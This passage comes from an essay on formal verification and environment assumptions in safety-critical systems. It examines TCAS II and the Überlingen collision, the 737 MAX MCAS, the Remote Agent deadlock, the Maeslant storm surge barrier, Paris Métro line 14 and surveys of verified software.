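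#### What the investigators have found

The official bodies have made weaker claims about the cause. The NTSB mentions "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor" and attributes this finding to Airbus's preliminary assessment. Neither the NTSB's text nor the FAA's directive mentions radiation. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator EASA issued in July, replaced the emergency order of the previous November. It still forbids L104 on the affected aircraft, but now also accepts newer ELACs that do not have the problem. Eight months after the incident, it still describes an ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor".

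#### What the critics dispute

Most of the criticism concerns the word "solar". The aviation newsletter Visual Approach (2025) checked satellite measurements of protons reaching the Earth and found nothing unusual on 30 October or in the week before. SIDC agrees that no solar proton event was in progress and considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause. Since cosmic rays arrive all the time, the quiet sun casts doubt on Airbus's wording but hardly any on the bit flip itself.

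Visual Approach also makes a better objection. A strong solar storm hit the Earth between 11 and 13 November, before airlines had removed L104, yet according to the newsletter, no aircraft was known to have pitched down. SIDC reports that radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level. Experts estimated that upsets could have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte of memory at the peak, or one per megabyte about every 17 hours. If ordinary background radiation could upset L104, the storm might be expected to have done so several times. But the peak was short, and perhaps only a few bits matter, and only at certain moments, such as a switchover. A small upset might also have gone unreported. The lack of known incidents is therefore only mild evidence against the radiation explanation.

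#### Daniels's conjecture

Aircraft designers have long known about bit flips, and both regulators publish guidance on them. Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who helped write the DO-178C standard, explains the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Airliners do not use radiation-hardened chips, he writes, because these are bigger, heavier and slower and need more power. Their memory typically corrects its own errors, but this does not protect the registers and cache inside the processor. The main defence is redundancy. Several computers do the same calculation, and the others outvote one with a flipped bit.

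Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear, whose software kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program detected the mismatch and restored the value from the other two.

Daniels suspects, though he makes clear he is guessing, that L104 introduced a new function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software had too little protection of its own. In its alert, Airbus describes L104 as supporting something called "Safety Beyond Standard", so the new version probably did add functions, but it is unknown whether any of them lacked a cross-check.

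If Daniels is right, JetBlue 1230 differs from the other three cases because the designers would have accounted for radiation but left a gap in the defences against it. Their mistake could still be called a false assumption, that no single flipped bit in the new function could move the elevators, but that assumption would be about the software rather than the physical world. Because the cause is unsettled, the incident is weak evidence about environment models.

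### What accident reports can and cannot establish

Accident reports are strongest as evidence of how a failure happened, and few other kinds of evidence about software failures are as good. The Ariane investigators recovered both inertial units from debris scattered over 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna, and read out their memories. This was lucky, because the rocket could transmit certain data only from whichever unit failed first. A simulation reproduced the failure, and the source code was consistent with it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered the technical causes established beyond reasonable doubt.

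Accident reports are less dependable as lists of causes. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin and Michael Höhl formally analyzed the Warsaw accident. According to RVS, Ladkin's research group at Bielefeld, they found fundamental causal factors that the Polish investigators had mentioned in the text of their report but left out of its list of probable causes. A researcher who counts causes from such lists will miss any that the investigators left out.

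Accident reports also give no rates. The Warsaw aircraft had made about 6,700 flights, and on nearly all of them both shock absorbers must have compressed in time. The left one may sometimes have lagged by two or three seconds on a dry runway with room to spare, but nobody would have written a report about that. To find out how often the designers' assumption was false, one would need recordings from all the landings. If everyone on the JetBlue flight had been wearing a seat belt, its dive might have been recorded only in a maintenance database, in an entry about a replaced computer.

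Driscoll argues that designers' experience cannot fill this gap. He estimates that a designer halfway through a 40-year career has spent less than 5,000 hours working hands-on with real systems. Safety requirements typically allow one failure in 10 million to one billion hours, and 2,000 such designers together would have only 10 million hours of experience. When a designer says that a failure cannot happen, this means only that the designer has not seen it in those 5,000 hours, which the world's A320s fly within a few days.

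Driscoll also explains why rare faults seldom reach the literature. He estimates that about 90% of faults are transient, so the faulty unit never goes back to the manufacturer. He says repair staff see many failures but do not write papers, companies dislike admitting to failures, and most engineers feel that something they will see once in a lifetime is not worth reporting. He gives no survey data for these claims. If he is roughly right, the published record leaves out many false assumptions that did little harm, along with the far larger number of assumptions that held. The four cases therefore can't show whether wrong physical assumptions cause trouble in one certified system in ten or one in ten thousand.

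## Accident reports: wrong assumptions about pilots

Pilots are part of the environment model when designers rely on them to carry out a cockpit computer's instructions or to stop a function that goes wrong. Fatal accidents happened because pilots did not react as the designers of two certified systems had assumed. These were the collision avoidance system TCAS II and MCAS, a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. Nobody had proved either system correct as built, although researchers had proved a theorem about a simplified model of TCAS. The accidents at Warsaw and over the Indian Ocean could not show how often the designers' assumptions were false, but for TCAS there are measurements of how often the assumption about pilots is false.

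### How TCAS II divides the work

TCAS II is the last defence against a mid-air collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works independently of the controllers. The unit in each aircraft interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio with their altitude. It recalculates the time until their closest approach every second. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' report on a 2002 collision, gives the thresholds for flight above 20,000 feet. The unit calls out "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the closest approach. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which typically orders the pilot to climb or descend.

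If both aircraft carry TCAS, one gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. *On the Formal Verification of the TCAS Conflict Resolution Algorithms*, a 1997 conference paper by Lygeros and Lynch from MIT, describes how the two units agree. The first to detect the threat picks a direction, preferably one that doesn't make the aircraft cross each other's altitude, and sends its choice to the other unit, which normally takes the opposite direction. Every aircraft has a unique identification number, and if the units disagree, the one with the higher number has to give way.

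TCAS II does not move the controls, so it relies heavily on pilots to follow its advisories. Under training guidance, the pilot should start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, with an acceleration of about a quarter of gravity. The usual target is a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Suppose a pilot in level flight takes the full 5 seconds to react. The aircraft moves about 40 feet in the 3 seconds or so it takes to reach the target rate, then about 670 feet in the remaining 27 seconds before the aircraft pass, for a total of roughly 710 feet. If both pilots do this, the aircraft pass about 1,420 feet apart. If one pilot ignores the advisory and stays level, they still pass 710 feet apart. But if one pilot does the opposite of the advisory, both aircraft climb or both descend, and they gain no separation.

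### What Lygeros and Lynch proved

Nancy Leveson's research group had written a formal specification of TCAS II in RSML, a language that describes a system by its possible states and the events that move it from one to another. Lygeros and Lynch asked not just about the software, but whether the computers, pilots and aircraft together would keep the aircraft apart.

They modelled each component, including the pilot, as a hybrid automaton, a mathematical machine in which some quantities change smoothly and others jump. An aircraft's altitude changes smoothly, for example, while its advisory jumps from nothing to "climb". In the pilot's automaton, one variable records whether the pilot follows the advisory and another records the delay. Pilots who follow the advisory apply a constant vertical acceleration until they reach the advised rate. Pilots who do not follow it can choose any vertical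 acceleration within set limits.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- There are exactly two aircraft, and both have TCAS.
- Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed.
- Both pilots follow their advisories, each within a bounded delay.
- After a finite number of changes, the advisories settle on a climb for one aircraft and a descent for the other.
- The aircraft are far enough apart at the start for the pilots to carry out the advisories before the closest approach.

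The proof follows a single quantity, S, which predicts the vertical gap at the moment when the aircraft are horizontally closest. Once both pilots have reached their advised rates, it is

$$S = h + uT$$

Here h is the present vertical gap and T is the time left until the closest horizontal approach. The rate u is the sum of the two advised rates minus an allowance for sensor error, and the gap grows at least this fast. In each second, T falls by one second, which takes u off the prediction, but h rises by at least u, which puts it back. So S never falls. At the closest approach T is zero and S equals the actual gap, so if S was large enough at the start, the actual gap is large enough at the end. (A longer formula covers the seconds before the pilots reach their rates.)

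If one pilot descends when told to climb, h may stop growing and S can fall to zero. Lygeros and Lynch left this case to future work, along with turning aircraft and encounters among three or more aircraft. Of these, the pilot who does the opposite of what the advisory says mattered most five years later. They only sketched their proofs, by hand, and had not yet shown that the advisories always settle. They also wrote that much of the real system's complexity came from considerations such as human factors, "which should be secondary to safety". They left that complexity out of their first model and planned to add it back gradually.

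Lygeros, Livadas and Lynch stated the limits openly. Their project's web page, *Formal Verification of the TCAS Algorithms*, offered "absolute confidence in the algorithm (under a set of assumptions)".

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. All 71 people died.

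Both aircraft had been cruising at 36,000 feet on crossing routes under Zurich's control. A single controller was handling the whole airspace from two workstations while his colleague rested. Management had tolerated this arrangement for years. Technicians working on the system had put the radar into a reduced mode without the visual conflict warning and switched off the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a warning on their own screens about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich.

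| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives a traffic warning | TCAS gives a traffic warning |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent |
| 34 | | Pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts down |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
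| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

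BFU cites a simulation in which the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories accurately. It also concludes that the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. But the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. He did not know about the advisories, because TCAS had no automatic link to the ground and he depended on the crews to report them by radio. The Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after their advisory, but he missed the report because another aircraft was calling him on his second frequency.

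TCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would obey its advisories, but the written rules conflicted on whether they had to. A technical annex from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) said pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, while ICAO's operating procedures left them free to use their "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow advisories but also called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's own manual ranked watching the sky and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The Tupolev's crew therefore broke the assumption behind TCAS by following the controller, which their manual ranked above TCAS. The German investigators listed the contradictory rules among the causes, and in October 2002 they recommended that ICAO require pilots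 to follow advisories whatever a controller says.

### A defence against the wrong kind of disobedience

The designers of TCAS had considered that pilots might disobey its advisories. Version 7, which both aircraft carried, could reverse them during an encounter, so that the aircraft first told to descend would be told to climb. It could do so only if at least 9 seconds had passed since the first advisory, at least 4 seconds remained, and the aircraft now told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have reduced pilots' trust in TCAS.

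Over Lake Constance, both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, and 8 seconds before the collision their altitudes differed by less than 100 feet. The conditions for a reversal were never met, so none occurred. The designers had allowed for a pilot who disobeys, but not for one who does so by descending alongside the other aircraft. The Qantas aircraft's filter similarly could handle false readings, but not two of them 1.2 seconds apart.

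Engineers had already developed a remedy before the accident, a modification called CP 112. In a later simulation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. Version 7.1 of TCAS II later introduced improved reversal logic. Some pilots had responded to the spoken order "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by flying the wrong way, and version 7.1 also replaced that order with "level off".

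Lygeros and Lynch's theorem required both pilots to follow their advisories. One pilot did not, so the collision does not refute the theorem. Anyone reading the conditions in 1997 could have seen that the result did not cover such an encounter, but only an accident or a measurement could have shown how often pilots disobeyed.

### How often pilots follow advisories

*What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports on radar data from nine million flight hours and classifies only 38% of the advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, the pilots flew in the opposite direction or did not follow the advisory. The results were markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still not flying almost a third of the advisories correctly.

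IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, cites the same study as finding that 34% of pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction, and says earlier studies had similar results. According to FlightGlobal, pilots responded worse to orders to climb or descend than to advisories in general. Compliance with these orders never exceeded 30%, and opposite reactions reached 22%. About half of the pilots did not achieve the required vertical rate, even with the generous margin the analysts allowed.

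The exact figures depend on how responses are scored. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), uses two scoring methods and compares results at different times after the advisory. A pilot who takes the full 5 seconds to react, as in the calculation above, reaches 1,500 feet per minute only after about 8 seconds, so an early check can count a slow but correct response as a failure. Airbus, citing a EUROCONTROL study, puts incorrect responses at "more than 40%". By any of these counts, pilots often do not behave as the theorem requires. If 38% of pilots comply and the two pilots in an encounter act independently, both comply in only about 14% of the encounters in which each gets an advisory.

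Yet airliners hardly ever collide. Most of the advisories that pilots disregarded must have come in encounters that would have ended safely anyway. EUROCONTROL admitted that its study was "not well placed" to say whether safety suffers. If M includes obedience by both pilots, P(¬M) is far above a half, so the inequality derived from Rushby's reasoning gives a useless bound on the chance of harm, even though the actual chance is small.

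The radar study also found aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic warnings, so their pilots received no instructions for avoiding a collision.

Two responses to such figures are to train pilots and to ask less of them. Airbus describes a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer, so that crews can follow an advisory more accurately. A second function reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. Connecting the autopilot largely replaces the assumption about the pilot's reaction time with assumptions about the autopilot, which engineers can at least test in a laboratory.

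### ACAS X and the pilot inside the theorem

ACAS X, the successor that the American regulator has been developing, takes its advisories from a large table computed in advance. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out from the motion of the aircraft when an advisory is safe and proved that result. They then compared the safe region with the table's advisories, instead of trying to prove the table correct line by line.

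*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof to test a method for restructuring such models, gives the form of the theorem. With L standing for the condition that an advisory is safe, it is

$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow [((\mathit{advisory};\,?L \;\cup\; \mathit{skip});\; \mathit{acc};\; \mathit{motion})^{*}]\;\mathit{nocol}$$

The left-hand side gives the starting conditions, which are that some simple initial facts hold and the current advisory is safe. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of the steps inside", and the star means that those steps can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass test L, or keeps the old one. Then the aircraft's vertical acceleration is set and the aircraft move. The conclusion is that no run ends in a collision.

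In these models, whether an advisory is safe depends partly on the pilot's assumed reaction time. If the other aircraft stays level and the required gap is 600 feet, the advisory is safe for the pilot who gained 710 feet after a 5-second delay. With a 10-second delay, the pilot gains only about 585 feet, so the same advisory is unsafe. If radar data show that pilots react more slowly than designers assumed, the designers can use the models to find which advisories they need to issue earlier.

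The comparison with the real table found cases in which ACAS X gave an advisory that the theorem did not show to be safe. The designers can examine each case, so the result is useful even to someone who doubts the pilot model. But the reaction time in the theorem is still an assumption, and a proof that allows for slow pilots does not necessarily allow for pilots who go the wrong way.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

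MCAS was software on the 737 MAX that automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false angle-of-attack reading had activated MCAS. The regulator had certified MCAS as part of the aircraft, without a formal proof.

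MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Such a design can look acceptable if pilots can be counted on to correct its faults. According to *Flying*, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar problem in which the stabiliser on the tail moves when it should not. Because the remedy was also familiar, Boeing left out specific training on MCAS.

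Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but under conditions that were too easy. The US safety board NTSB criticised the test in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had made the stabiliser move as a faulty MCAS would move it, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that would cause the fault. The test pilots therefore did not face the other warnings that reading would set off.

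On the accident flights, those warnings came all at once. They included the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and an alert that sensors disagreed, according to Aerospace America. The pilots did not immediately carry out the procedure for stopping MCAS. Boeing and the regulator had expected the crews to react differently, said the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as quoted by Flight Safety Foundation.

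The designers had in effect relied on the sensor seldom failing and on the pilot coping when it did. But a false reading also sets off alarms that make it harder for the pilot to respond. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the sensor gives a dangerous false reading on one flight in 100,000, and one pilot in 100 fails to stop MCAS in a quiet simulator. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in 10 million flights. If one pilot in five fails when the cockpit is full of alarms, the correct figure is one in 500,000, which is 20 times worse.

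Boeing was not breaking a clear rule. The NTSB noted that the American regulator, in its guidance, let manufacturers make such assumptions about pilots without clearly telling them to consider several alerts at once.

### Whether writing the assumption down helped

For TCAS, an explicit model of pilot response helped people find the error. The model specified a time, an acceleration and a vertical rate, so analysts could compare it with radar tracks from thousands of flights. They found that 38% of pilots responded as expected. They could not have calculated this figure if the design had only assumed that pilots would respond "appropriately". Engineers could also vary the model when they tested CP 112 on the Überlingen encounter and when they worked out which ACAS X advisories are safe.

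Boeing also stated its assumption explicitly, in the hazard assessments for the flight controls, and tested it on pilots. The important difference is that ordinary operations tested it much less often than the TCAS assumption. Pilots receive enough TCAS advisories for analysts to measure their responses without waiting for a crash. MCAS faults were so rare that, before the Lion Air crash, a simulator was practically the only place to see how pilots would react, and a badly designed simulation could not reveal that the assumption was wrong.

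Fixing an error takes longer than finding it. CP 112 existed before the Überlingen collision but had not been installed in the aircraft, and nearly two decades later radar data still showed pilots flying against their advisories. The second 737 MAX crash came little more than four months after the first.

In September 2019, the safety board recommended "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about pilots (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). It also asked Boeing to change designs, procedures or training where necessary, so that a pilot who does something unexpected is less likely to cause an accident. Boeing's eventual changes to MCAS included comparing both angle-of-attack sensors, so that safety after a single false reading no longer depends entirely on the crew. The board asked for similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft, since other manufacturers could have relied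 on the same guidance.

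## The field record of systems built with proofs

Nobody had proved the airliners' systems correct, so their accidents don't show how well proved systems perform. Finding that out requires following systems built with formal methods through ordinary service, including the ones that gave no trouble. Some developers write a formal specification and prove nothing about it, some check a design, and a few prove properties of the code itself. A later fault therefore counts against a proof only if the proof covered the faulty part.

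### Remote Agent

In May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft launched seven months earlier. It worked from goals rather than the detailed command sequences that spacecraft usually receive from the ground. It planned how to reach those goals and diagnosed faults along the way, and its Executive component carried out the plans by running many tasks at once.

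Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had used the model checker SPIN on part of the Executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that the group hand-wrote a 500-line model of about 3,000 lines of code. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more week. The group found five errors, four of them concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks interrupt one another at particular moments. The programmers thought they would probably not have found those four otherwise.

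The Remote Agent took over on 17 May and had met 70% of its objectives by the next morning, when the Executive stopped. Two of its tasks had deadlocked, meaning that each was waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The programmers had tried to prevent lost signals with a counter that went up by one whenever a signal arrived. A task was supposed to look at the counter before going to sleep. The deadlock happened like this:

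1. Task A compares the counter with the value it had last time. They are equal, so no new signal has arrived, and A's next step is to sleep until one does.
2. Before A can take that step, the computer switches to task B.
3. B sends the signal. The counter goes up, but A is not asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
4. B goes to sleep until A signals back.
5. The computer returns to A, which goes to sleep without looking at the counter again.

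The fix is to prevent the computer from switching tasks between the check and the sleep. Havelund and colleagues had found the same mistake in other code in 1997 and proposed the same fix. The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of testing on the flight system testbed. After the flight, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames group the source code without revealing where the error was, and the group found it over a weekend, partly because some members recognised the pattern.

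The 1997 check did not cover the faulty code, which programmers wrote after the check had ended, so the deadlock did not refute any theorem. Havelund and colleagues had also simplified the code informally to build their model, and they admit that this may have left out errors. Even for the part they checked, their work was a very effective search for bugs rather than a proof about the code.

Even so, an assumption failed, if one team member remembers correctly. Garret (2016) writes in *Formal Verification*, a mailing list post, that the developers wanted a verified core that would keep the whole program free of deadlocks, whatever anyone built on top of it. He had believed this would work and thinks the flight showed that it didn't. In the scheme of four kinds of failure, this is a false assumption about surrounding software. Havelund and colleagues write that they ran their check to evaluate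 the technique, not to validate the Remote Agent, so some developers may have expected more of the core than the checkers had promised.

The deadlock did little harm because the designers had allowed for errors in the program. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could switch the Remote Agent off. The team found the error within a day, and on the Friday the program met its remaining objectives with the error still in place. The team had written a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought it was insufficiently tested and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

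### The Maeslant storm surge barrier

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from the North Sea with two hollow doors, each 210 metres long, which rest in docks on opposite banks. To close the waterway, the control system floods the docks so that the doors float, pushes the doors out into the channel, and lets water into them until they sink to the bottom. A program called BOS decides when to close the barrier, using weather forecasts, measured water levels and flood simulations.

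The designers gave the decision to a computer because they thought people would get it wrong about once in 1,000 times. *Verification and Formal Methods*, a survey of industrial projects by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), puts the target for the system at about one in 10,000. *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, puts it at one in 100,000.

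#### What the formal work covered

The developers of BOS specified its data and operations in Z, a notation built on set theory, and the order of its actions in Promela, SPIN's input language. They used SPIN to check the designs of three critical subsystems, which monitor the other subsystems, collect measurements and send commands to the barrier. They first checked the designs against a model of the environment in which nothing went wrong, corrected the defects they found, and then repeated the checks with faults added. Woodcock and colleagues report that the results persuaded the client to re-specify significant parts of the product.

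The detailed design of BOS contained 20,000 lines of Z. Programmers then wrote 200,000 lines of C++ by hand, and nobody proved that this code matched the design. The design itself was only partly verified, because the developers left the most important part out of the formal work. Goorden and colleagues point out that nobody formalised the script that contains the rules for when and how to close the barrier.

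The software seems to have done well. By 2009, Woodcock and colleagues knew of no major defects and described the remaining faults as minor. Other researchers later compared the C++ code of one component, which determines whether the water will rise too high, with its Z specification and found some discrepancies, according to *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025).

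#### The reassessment of 2006

The Maeslant barrier as a whole was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 closures. On 14 February 2006, a member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament said that the real failure rate was one in nine, citing letters from the province and the water board. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (De Deugd, 2006) confirms that the barrier missed its target in a statutory assessment, and calculates how a failure rate of one in 100 would affect the land behind it.

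These figures are calculated probabilities, not counts of failed closures. No storm had yet required the barrier to close. No one gave causes in the parliamentary exchange either, though one member asked the government how the problem had arisen.

A barrier can fail in many ways unrelated to software. *Introduction to Risk Based Asset Maintenance* (2019), a presentation about the barrier, has a fault tree for one step, opening a dock door, that includes the winch, the safety catch, the drive, the power supply and the software. According to *Failure Analysis of the Hydraulic Drive System in a Storm Surge Barrier* (2001), the hydraulic drive and its controls had to fail less than once in a million operations to keep the whole barrier at one failure in 1,000.

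If BOS fails once in 10,000 closures and the whole barrier fails once in 100, BOS can cause at most 1 in 100 of the barrier's failures, and perfect decision software would hardly have lowered the barrier's failure rate. This rough calculation assumes that BOS meets its target, and it leaves out the separate programs that move the doors.

The assumption about people is easier to trace. The designers had excluded people because people make wrong decisions, but people can also repair a pump. In the 2006 exchange, a member asked why the government now wanted to use people to solve the problem when the designers had chosen automation to rule out human error. The barrier first closed for a storm on 8 November 2007. H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007) reports that a computer ran the closure while three teams of specialists, nearly 20 people, stood by in case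 something went wrong.

Successful closures say little about such small probabilities. The barrier has one test closure a year, plus the occasional storm. Suppose that 25 closures in a row succeed. If the true failure rate were one in nine, the chance of such a run would be

$$\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{25} \approx 0.05$$

If the failure rate were one in 100, the chance of such a run would be 78%, and at one in 1,000 it would be 98%. The run would be good evidence against a rate of one in nine, but it could barely distinguish one in 100 from one in 1,000. To demonstrate a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the operators would need about 3,000 closures without a failure. Closures with 20 specialists on site also don't test whether the barrier works unattended.

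#### Later checks

Between 2009 and 2012, Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the barrier, renovated its control system. In 2014 it emerged that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate the renovated system's reliability, according to a minister's letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2019* (2019). This did not show that the system was unreliable, and the barrier closed successfully in a storm on 3 January 2018. But Rijkswaterstaat had to add other safeguards, which independent experts review every year, and start redesigning the software.

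Formal specifications can become hard to understand over time. Goorden and colleagues report that Rijkswaterstaat's contractors no longer know enough Z and Promela to understand fully what the developers of BOS wrote about 30 years earlier. When Goorden and colleagues modelled part of the unformalised script, they found that it listed steps without giving the reasons for them. One of their first rules allowed BOS to raise the water in the docks only after the harbour control centre had confirmed a message. Experts on the barrier told them that if no confirmation comes in time, BOS should issue a warning and carry on. A controller that provably obeyed the original rule could have failed to raise the water during a storm because the confirmation never arrived.

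Beers and colleagues modelled a different program, BESW, which operates the pumps, valves and dock doors on commands from BOS. The official description of BESW contains 15,000 lines of low-level control code, and nobody had formally checked it. Of the 40 properties they tested, 36 held immediately and one was fundamentally wrong. They also found that when some pumps break down, BESW can switch on more of the others than the electricity budget allows. This is an error in the specification, since any code that followed the official description would do the same.

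Beers and colleagues also relied on a model of the environment. To keep the number of states manageable, they assumed that BOS gives its orders in a sensible sequence and never, for instance, sends a door out while its dock is closed. The official description of BESW does not rule out such an order, so their results for BESW depend on the behaviour of BOS, including the script that its developers never formalised.

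The official estimate of the barrier's reliability may have similar gaps. Waasdorp (2025), a thesis from Delft, responds to concerns that the analysis omits relevant ways the barrier could fail. A fault tree can include only the failures somebody has thought of, and the planners at Thule had similarly not accounted for the rising moon.

No proved property is known to have failed in service at the Maeslant barrier. The barrier as a whole missed its reliability target, but most of it was outside the formal work. The public record doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to machinery, software or maintenance.

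### Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since October 1998. Its developers used the B method. They started with an abstract model of what the program had to do, then added detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version still satisfied the previous one. They continued until the model was close enough to ordinary code to translate.

The developers used B only for the safety-critical third of the software, which starts and stops the trains and opens and closes the train and platform doors. Woodcock and colleagues list 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada, and 27,800 proofs. Tools found about 92% of the proofs automatically. People guided the other 2,250 or so, which took 7.1 person-months. The developers tested the whole system but not individual units of the code, and all of these tests succeeded.

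That is an impressive result for software of this size, but it comes from testing, not service. Woodcock and colleagues give no count of faults after the line opened, though they report that its 17 trains carried 350,000 passengers a day. An older system, which its developers had also specified and verified with B, had controlled the speed of trains on the RER A commuter line since 1989, and seven billion passengers had used it by the time of the survey.

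The engineers of line 14 also needed fewer assumptions than those of the Remote Agent. Each safety-critical part runs as a single uninterruptible task that repeats every 350 milliseconds. The Remote Agent's deadlock could not occur inside such a part, because the computer never switches to another task between a check and the action that follows. Signals between the trains and the trackside equipment could still arrive at awkward times. The trains have no driver, so the engineers did not have to predict a driver's reactions, and a metro operator controls its trains, track and doors far more than an airline controls the weather. A proof about trains still depends on the brakes working as well as modeled, but an operator can measure them regularly.

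A related project, the driverless shuttle that opened at Roissy airport in 2007, came close to repeating a mistake from Ariane 5, whose engineers had carried an old assumption onto a new rocket without writing it down. The shuttle was adapted from one at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and its engineers had to modify and extend the old requirements because the new shuttle had computers along the track. These changes caused several problems that the developers found only when they built the formal model. Building it made people work through the differences between the two systems before the shuttle carried anyone.

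### Where the recorded faults were

Woodcock and colleagues report how many faults were found in a few other systems after the formal work. The numbers are small, and the formal work varies greatly in depth.

| System | Formal work | Faults reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point unit of the T800 transputer, a processor chip | Proof that a reference program meets the arithmetic standard, then a derivation of the chip's microcode | Two |
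| Mondex, an electronic cash card | More than 200 pages of proof by hand | None in the parts the formal work covered |
| Certification authority for Multos smart cards | Formal specification and a model check for deadlock, but no proofs of correctness | Four in the first year, in 100,000 lines |
| Tokeneer ID Station, which controls entry to a secure room | Formal specification, and proofs about 9,939 lines of code | None between delivery in 2006 and the 2009 survey |

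Both transputer faults came from outside the proof. One was a bug in the program that translated the proved microcode into the chip's assembly code, which is a plain case of a false assumption about surrounding software. The other was a change someone made by hand to the translated code to speed it up. This case is slightly different, because the chip no longer contained the code the developers had verified.

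Tokeneer's developers connected it to simulated devices instead of real fingerprint readers and doors. Independent testers found two failures within the project's scope, both of them items missing from the user manual. The absence of code failures is good evidence that the code was correct, but almost no evidence that the model of the devices was.

The Mondex entry has a different limitation, because it counts only errors in the parts that the formal work covered. If a card had failed because its chip behaved unexpectedly, or because somebody found a way to read its memory from outside, the failure would not have counted. Such a record can show that proofs prevent coding errors, but it cannot show how often the environment model is wrong.

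### The wider population

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent list of verified systems in real use. The team identified 65 candidates through a literature search and a questionnaire between December 2020 and October 2021, and kept the 32 that met their criteria for both proof and deployment. They could confirm that 21 of the 32 were still in use or under development.

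The survey's main table lists the size of each system, the properties its developers proved, the tools they used and the effort in person-years, but not faults in service. The survey is therefore evidence that people can build and deploy such systems, but it does not provide a failure rate.

Of the 32 systems, 19 are compilers, software libraries or operating systems, including seL4. Their environment consists largely of processors and other software. Only seven systems belong to aeronautics, transport or nuclear power, where a false assumption about weather, brakes or sensors could kill people. Even a complete fault record for all 32 would therefore be a poor guide to how well proofs hold up when they depend on a model of the physical world.

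The list is also incomplete. Of the systems described above, it includes only the Roissy shuttle. Some of the others, such as the Multos authority, would not have met a strict requirement for proof, but line 14 seems to belong on the list. Without a full list of verified systems, nobody can calculate their failure rate.

#### Why failures go missing

People volunteer their successes more readily than their failures. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 54 projects, 48 of them through a questionnaire, and in 92% respondents said that formal methods had improved quality. None reported a decline. Woodcock and colleagues describe the sample as "highly biased", because it included only projects known to have used formal methods and respondents had often worked on those projects. Huang and colleagues had a related problem with commercial systems, for which they had to rely on documents or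 interviews, often from the developers themselves.

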